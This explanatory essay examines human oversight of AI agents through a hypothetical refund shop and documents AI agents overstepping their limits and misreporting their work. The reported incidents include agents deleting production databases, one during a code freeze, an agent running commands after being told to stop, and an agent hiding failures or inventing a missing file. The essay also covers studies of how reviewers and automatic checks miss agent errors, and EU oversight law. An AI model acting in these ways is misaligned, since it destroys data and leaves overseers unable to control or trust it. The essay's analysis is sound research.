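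This gap was not specific to AI. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

Either a narrower token or the delay would probably have prevented the loss. The delay would have worked even though nobody checked the command beforehand, because Crane noticed quickly and was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A newer model might be less likely to delete things, but the token would give it the same access.

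A reviewer would plausibly have helped too, since a programmer asked to delete storage halfway through fixing a login problem has good reason to refuse. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that it held live data, so a reviewer who had already approved dozens of commands that day might have let it through. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands.

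The refund shop could make the same mistake. Suppose its agent has the key limited to £100, but someone has saved the finance manager's login in a folder the agent can read. The agent can then do anything the finance manager can. It would never open the folder on an ordinary day, but it might if its own key stopped working.

PocketOS was also lucky to have lost a whole volume, because Railway keeps safeguards against that kind of loss. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped data inside a database asked for the same rescue, and Railway called the two cases "very different scenarios" for that reason. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that a company can undo some errors only if it has prepared for them, and others not at all. A company can't undo an email that the wrong person has read. A mistaken refund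 is in between, since the company can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it.

### A freeze, a stop order and a skipped question

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which offers AI programming tools, destroyed a software founder's database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. In *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, Danilchenko counts this and the PocketOS incident among four such losses in ten months. The Replit agent evidently could still change the live system, so the freeze depended on the agent following instructions. Withdrawing its permission to write to the live database would have enforced the freeze without any reviewer.

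The decision would also have been unusually easy for a reviewer, who could have rejected the command without understanding it because no changes are allowed during a freeze. To approve a refund, a reviewer has to work out whether £70 is the right amount.

Having a person present does not help if the agent ignores them. Crane describes an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the user had epistemic access and good intentions but no causal power. A supervisor at the shop would be in the same position if the "stop" button only sent the refund agent a message asking it to stop, so the button has to cut off the payments.

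In February 2026, a website owner lost a live database partly because a confirmation step was missing. The owner's timeline is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The owner was updating the site with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a written description. Terraform keeps a file listing what already exists, but the owner had left it on an old computer. A command then ran with automatic approval, which skips Terraform's usual confirmation prompt, and wiped the live database and its snapshots. Amazon, which hosted the site, still had a copy and restored the database in about a day.

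Terraform normally lists what it will destroy before asking for approval, so a person who read the list would probably have stopped. But the owner also made a mistake by forgetting the file. The owner later set up separate backups and turned on deletion protection, which guard against mistakes by both people and agents.

### Mistakes with customers and money

A deleted database is hard to overlook, but mistakes with customers can go unnoticed, and good accounts of them are scarcer. Krishna describes a major airline whose customer service agent began offering free, legally binding tickets without being told to. She doesn't name the airline or say when this happened or how many tickets the agent gave away. By her account, the missing safeguard was a limit in the booking system on what the agent could offer. A reviewer would probably have noticed a ticket priced at zero, because it looks much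 stranger than a £70 refund on a £70 order.

In a better-documented but more modest airline case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The chatbot had no power to issue a refund, so a gate in front of the payment system would not have prevented the error. Staff could hardly have approved every answer in a live chat, so testing the chatbot's answers against the airline's policy would have been more practical. The refund agent has the same weakness in its last step, because an email that promises £70 can cause trouble even if the shop pays only £40.

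After Crane restored PocketOS's three-month-old backup, his newest customers no longer had accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Before Railway recovered the data, he expected the clean-up to take weeks. Someone reviewing the agent's commands would not have caught these charges, because the agent didn't make them. Catching them requires regularly comparing the bills with the list of accounts. The shop similarly needs to compare its refunds with its returned goods.

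### The television series that an agent may not have deleted

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* (summarised in Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server, and that nobody could recover the files. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

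TV4 denies that an agent deleted the series, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster blames human error and a failed backup. A broadcaster has reasons to play down an embarrassing accident, but the claim that an agent was responsible rests on sources whom nobody outside the newspaper can question. The cause remains disputed unless better evidence appears.

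According to TV4, the missing safeguard was a working backup, which would have saved the series no matter who deleted it. Having a reviewer approve the agent's actions would not have helped if a person deleted the files. An audit trail could settle the dispute if it recorded which account deleted the files and whether a person or an agent was using it.

### What a collection of failures cannot show

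Several organisations collect such cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, describes 188 in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for controlling agents, but even a neutral body's list of failures would not count the times agents did the same work without trouble. Without that count, a company deciding whether to use an agent can't tell whether agents cause damage in one job in a thousand or one in a million.

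The list also can't show whether oversight prevents damage. Suppose that 141 of the 188 cases, or 75%, involved agents that nobody was supervising. This sounds like a strong argument for supervision, but it depends on how much of all agent work is unsupervised:

| Share of all agent work that is unsupervised | Damage rate of unsupervised work compared with supervised work |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7 times as high |
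| 75% | The same |
| 90% | One-third as high |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Tang and colleagues found approval steps in 3% of workflows, while Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of tool calls. Even if we knew the share of work that is supervised, the comparison could mislead because companies may supervise their riskiest agents most closely. Supervised work could then have more accidents even though supervision helps prevent them.

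A list of agents' failures also doesn't show how often people would have failed at the same work. Employees delete databases and overpay customers too, and the shop's alternative to the agent may be ten tired clerks.

Some failures are also much more likely than others to be included in a collection of incidents. A company that loses its database in nine seconds makes the news, while one that overpays a customer by £30 may never notice. Companies rarely make near misses public, such as a £700 refund that a limit blocked. The list therefore over-represents sudden, visible losses, which may partly explain why programming agents appear in it more often than refund agents.

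Entries in incident monitors can be wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), part of an international incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". According to Crane, 30 hours was how long he had waited to hear whether Railway could recover the data, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. The summary omits the later recovery. Anyone compiling a list from the first headlines about the Swedish series would also have counted it as an agent's failure.

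Collections of incidents are still useful for finding weaknesses. A single case shows that an agent may use a key it finds in an unrelated file, and a company can search its own files for such keys without knowing how often this happens. But estimating how much difference oversight makes also requires records of successful work.

In Anthropic's records of its own staff's use of Claude Code, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention did not ruin the results, but it may not have improved them either, because a better model would both succeed more often and need less correcting.

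## Do human reviewers catch agents' mistakes?

People supervised automatic systems in chemical plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why they often struggle. Engineers automate a process partly because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the same operator to do whatever they couldn't automate, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

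Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a mostly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions as they happen, only whether the results look acceptable.

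Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched for a year is out of practice, and running a failing plant takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice on the job. A refund clerk who has spent a year approving the agent's work faces a mild version of this problem when a case arrives that the agent can't handle.

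Unlike the plant operator, the clerk gets requests all day, so the difficulty is taking each one seriously. Automation bias can affect even the first request if the clerk assumes the agent is probably right. Approval fatigue builds up over many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for users who gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

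### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. This command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

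The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The other counts follow from these:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
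| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers alone missed 86% of the commands, and the check alone missed 11.0% (116 commands). Together, the check and a tester would have missed 10.4% (110 commands), so adding a person to the check reduces misses only slightly.

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check seem to have looked harmless to people too. The check would have stopped most of the commands the testers caught, so the testers added less than they might have if their catches had been independent of the check's.

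Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the drop may reflect which testers got that far.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people would probably check a command more carefully if it could affect their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is consistent with the experiment,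 but it is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to work in, a model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The experiment planted only dangerous commands, so the 89% doesn't measure how much harmless work the check would stop. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its staff's sessions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote at the time that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes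 changes to live systems themselves.

The experiment used only programming commands, and refunds may be harder to judge. Most programmers who read a command that deletes a live database will see the danger, but a £70 refund on a £70 order looks normal. Both a clerk and an automatic check might therefore catch fewer bad refunds than these figures suggest.

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of single permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are safe. If 99% of the shop's refund requests were correct, a perfect clerk would approve 99% of them. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks, so they are clearly willing to disagree with the agent. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they must have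 read at least some of it. Plans also come up far less often than permission requests, which can appear dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### A clearer display and false confidence

If reviewers miss mistakes because the evidence is hard to read, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested this idea with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

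In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log. A clerk who reads "refund sent" in the agent's summary without checking the payment system takes the same risk.

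The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took the longest to review. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

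Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The refund agent's usual steps would also look reasonable, even when they lead to a refund of £70 instead of £40. A list of steps shows whether the agent took the right kind of action, but not whether it read the email correctly.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

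The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but also rejected two correct answers with the old one.

The study's twelve participants are too few for firm conclusions. The margins of error are wide enough that the new display could have either helped or harmed accuracy, and the rise in false confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. The researchers also wrote the checklists and highlights by hand, whereas a system that generated them automatically would make mistakes. Participants could redo the task in a browser, which may have narrowed the difference in results between the two displays, but a clerk with a minute per refund could not keep doing that.

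### Other experiments found higher catch rates

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the rest it had a defect that the tests didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

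Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that an earlier step may have made unsafe. In one example, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks permission to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Among 80 volunteers, those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests.

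The same weakness in prompts appears in real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 incident reports partly to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed how 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions.

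| Experiment | What people checked | Share that was wrong | Wrong items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding commands | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with hidden defects | One task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | An agent's requests, in an ordinary prompt | Half | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A web agent's answers | Half | 54% |
| Yan | Everyday actions | 7 in 18 | 60% |

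The lowest rate comes from the experiment where bad items were rarest, which fits Bainbridge's view that operators don't watch closely for a failure they hardly ever see. But the experiments also differ in many other ways, such as how hard the mistakes were to spot, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity. If the shop's agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, the clerks are closer to the testers in the first row than to the volunteers who saw a bad request half the time. So rates from experiments with many planted mistakes are probably too optimistic for the shop.

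Reviewers would see mistakes more often if they received only suspicious cases, but Yan found that this may not be enough. For a second group of participants, a model handled eight routine actions by itself and passed on ten, including all seven in which the agent went too far. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. Some of these actions were harmless or even welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% allowed. But 43% also let the agent read private messages. In the shop, a clerk who receives only flagged refunds may still approve many of the bad ones, especially if the screen doesn't explain why each was flagged.

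Seeing a failure seems to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they caught only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the exact rates are uncertain. If the pattern holds, a clerk who sees a payment bounce might check the next refund more carefully, but not those later in the day.

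### Reviewers can also reject correct work

In the earlier example, clerks caught 30 of the agent's 50 wrong refunds and missed 20. That count left out correct refunds that the clerks might wrongly change. If they wrongly changed 1% of the other 4,950, they would add about 50 mistakes, for a total of about 70, compared with 50 without the clerks. To reduce the number of wrong refunds, the clerks must wrongly change fewer than 30 of the 4,950 correct ones, or about 0.6%.

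Reviewers in the experiments made this kind of mistake much more often. With an ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 8% of legitimate requests, and Yan's participants who reviewed every action blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. At 6%, the shop would turn down nearly 300 valid refunds a day. Turning down a valid refund may only delay it until someone checks it again, so it can cost less than a wrong payment. The shop needs to know how often clerks make each mistake and what each one costs.

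A review of experiments on people working with AI also found that adding a person can lower accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Teams of a person and an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23.

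The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was more accurate, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

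Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, though their review did not test this. If they are right, the shop's clerks would help most with refunds they judge better than the agent does, such as those that depend on whether a customer's story is plausible, and least with counting the days since delivery.

These experiments predate today's agents. In most of them, an AI system gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is fairly similar to an approval gate. But researchers chose the tasks, which may not be typical of work in companies, and the results varied a great deal across the 106 experiments. The shop therefore can't infer from the average whether its own clerks help.

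The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants got feedback on the right answers as they went. Teams tended to do better in those conditions. The difference was largest when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31. With both, they seemed to do better, by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so something else about them may explain the difference.

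Customers rarely report overpayments, so a refund clerk gets feedback mostly on underpayments. Over time, the clerk could learn to catch underpayments but keep missing overpayments.

People can also improve an agent's results by helping during the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. In one of them, by Shao and colleagues, collaboration improved results with both real and simulated users, although communication problems meant that the simulated users needed more steps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants' help reduced the number of remaining hidden defects from 71 to 43. In each of these cases, people could change the plan, supply missing information or repair the result, rather than only approve or decline it.

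### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Two of the researchers who argued against fully autonomous agents in 2025 have since criticised the usual alternative, human oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) still think oversight is essential, but they argue that it "degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying work. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, so the longer they rely on an agent, the less able they become to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as Bainbridge's irony applied to AI agents.

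Experiments have repeatedly shown that people accept wrong suggestions, and Anthropic's testers missed more as the number of prompts grew. Skill in the underlying work also seems to matter. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

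The evidence is much weaker for the argument's central step, that people get worse at overseeing agents after months of doing it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on fading skills and weaker critical thinking among heavy AI users, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. But writing an essay differs from reviewing an agent, and people can misjudge their own decline. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show a lasting decline either, because a tester who is careless after 50 prompts may be attentive again the next morning. Researchers could test the claim by having some clerks approve refunds for a year while others handle refunds themselves, then checking how well each group catches the same planted errors.

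Clerks who never learned to do the work themselves may also miss the agent's mistakes. In 1983, Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A shop that hires its first clerks after installing the agent would lack those skills from the start.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop through training. Companies commonly train models on people's reactions and evaluate agents partly by whether users approve of their work. Suppose the refund agent's supplier does this, and a tired clerk approves "£70, damaged item, within 30 days" at once but hesitates over a request that lists the kettle and the toaster separately. If the supplier counts each quick approval as a success, training will favour the short version, even if nobody intends it to. The next agent will then show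 clerks less detail, so they will approve even more quickly.

This loop is a conjecture, although parts of it have some support. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes hide their failures, for example by making up a file they could not find. They fear that an agent could learn which failures its reviewers tend to overlook. But they don't present a case in which approvals by tired reviewers changed a model's training and the new model then made its reviewers less careful. The loop also depends on the supplier training on approvals without checking whether the approved work was right. If an auditor's findings counted for more in training than the clerk's approval, the short summary would lose its advantage whenever it hid a mistake.

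### Adaptation, better tools and better agents

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a plan already running. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, and that some improvements, such as stronger reasoning, can make errors harder to oversee.

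The experiments suggest that people can adapt if they get feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the rise, although Anthropic's testers got worse with repetition. The shop's clerks are unlikely to improve by approving more refunds if nobody tells them which approvals were wrong.

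Mitchell and colleagues only partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They reply that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and they expect both to decline. Explanations can also be wrong or make people too trusting, and a better display can't relieve the fatigue of a long shift. The third Microsoft study supports their caution, since the new display raised confidence without helping people find more errors. Hossain and colleagues had more success when they added the user's original instructions and the combined effect of the agent's steps to the prompt. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24%, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At 5,000 refunds a day, that would add more than 23 hours of daily work.

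The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while current safety rules require oversight. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because users want different and sometimes conflicting things. And if developers align agents by training them on people's preferences, the agents will learn carelessness from careless reviewers.

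This reply is stronger against the idea that agents will need no oversight than against the suggestion that software should do most of the overseeing. Anthropic's results support that suggestion for dangerous coding commands. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks, but as a supplement to human review. Giving software the larger role would bring back Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm stops working. If the shop's automatic check blocks nothing for a week, the agent may have improved or the check may have broken. The shop won't know which unless somebody submits a refund that the check should block.

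## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act sets out what a person overseeing an AI system must be able to do, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, and only from December 2027. An agent that refunds customers for broken kettles is probably outside these rules, although other laws already cover some of what it does.

If the shop also sells to customers in the EU, the Act can apply to it even if its offices are elsewhere, because the Act covers companies outside the EU whose AI systems produce output used there.

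### Which agents are high-risk?

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general rules for AI systems and models cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Fuller guidance may take a while, since on 16 November 2026 the Act's advisory forum was still discussing agents as a possible topic for future work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

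Under the EU AI Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. An agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or if it is intended for one of the specific uses that Annex III lists within eight broad areas. For most businesses, the important uses are recruiting staff, managing workers, judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

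An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not include refunds. A small extension of its job could change that. Deciding which customers may pay in instalments would involve judging their creditworthiness, and scoring clerks on how they handled their cases would be helping to manage workers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. A hiring agent therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter approves every rejection. A provider can claim an exemption for some minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among agents. If one agent reads CVs, another scores them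 and a third drafts the rejections, the guidelines treat the three as a single system.

Under the draft, if a supplier presents a system as broadly useful, such as an agent advertised for any business task, and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will take its intended purpose to include them. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the sales page shows the agent sorting job applications. Read literally, the draft means a shop using such an agent only for refunds would still be using a high-risk system.

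A company can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. If the shop used its customer-service agent to screen job applicants, it would be responsible for the agent's design as well as its use.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026).

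### What must an overseer be able to do?

Suppose the shop buys a second agent to screen applications for clerks' jobs, which would be a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's rule on human oversight, begins with a general duty to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The shop's own financial losses are not among these risks.

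Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice problems, such as the hiring agent rejecting everyone from one town
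- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action in advance. Article 14 requires such approval only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For those systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk agents, a human on the loop may be enough. An annual audit alone would probably not be enough, because people must be able to oversee the system while it runs.

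The words "safe state" matter more for an agent than for software that only gives advice. If a supervisor stopped the refund agent after it sent £40 but before it closed the case, the next run might pay the customer again. To stop safely, the agent would have to record the payment first, or at least mark the case for a clerk to check.

The duty concerning automation bias is much easier to meet formally than in practice. A provider could display a warning and say that reviewers are now aware of the problem, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though they knew they were being evaluated. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could still decide that a warning was not enough.

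As deployer, the shop has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell any affected staff and their representatives about the hiring agent before putting it into use, and it must tell applicants that it is using the agent on them.

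If the shop has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities.

Competence and authority correspond roughly to the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. Article 26 is vaguer about working conditions. "Necessary support" could include enough time to read an application, but the Act doesn't specify how much or expressly forbid paying overseers a bonus for clearing the queue.

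### When do the duties start?

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far for high-risk systems, on quality management. European standards bodies are still writing the others, so a supplier of AI hiring agents must design for Article 14 without an official standard for effective oversight.

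A system already on the market when the rules take effect does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. This exception may be hard to apply to agents, because their suppliers often replace the underlying language model. A new model can change which applicants an agent rejects even if the user interface stays the same.

Some parts of the Act apply to the refund agent today. Since August 2026, people dealing with an AI system must generally be able to tell that it is one, so customers should not mistake the agent for a clerk. The shop must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendments clarified that it need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation also covers agents.

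### When is human involvement more than nominal?

Data protection law may do more to help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 has applied since 2018, and it applies whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

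Rejecting a job application or a loan would usually be significant enough. Refusing a £40 refund for a broken kettle is a harder case. The sum is small, but consumer law often gives the customer a right to a remedy, so they could argue that the refusal has a legal effect.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three grounds on which Article 22 allows such decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

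Having a clerk approve every refusal takes the shop outside Article 22 only if the clerk has a real part in the decision. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends assessing the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A clerk with six seconds per case lacks the capacity to overrule the agent, even with full authority to do so, and one who earns a bonus for agreeing with it lacks independence.

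Dutch guidance is similar. NL Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that human intervention should not be "merely symbolic". Under the consultation draft, reviewers needed the authority to override the algorithm, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

Courts have also discounted human review that is only nominal. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it barred for alleged fraud, but the court found the staff's part in the decisions little more than symbolic. In the same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a "recommendation" from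 the refund agent could count as the decision if clerks nearly always follow it.

Review on request also takes much less time than reviewing everything. Suppose the agent refuses 250 of its 5,000 daily claims and 50 of those customers object. If a clerk spends ten minutes on each objection, the reviews take just over eight hours, a tenth of the time needed to check every decision. The clerk would also have the customer's account of what went wrong, which a routine approval screen may leave out. But review on request protects only people who know they can object, and it will not find overpayments.

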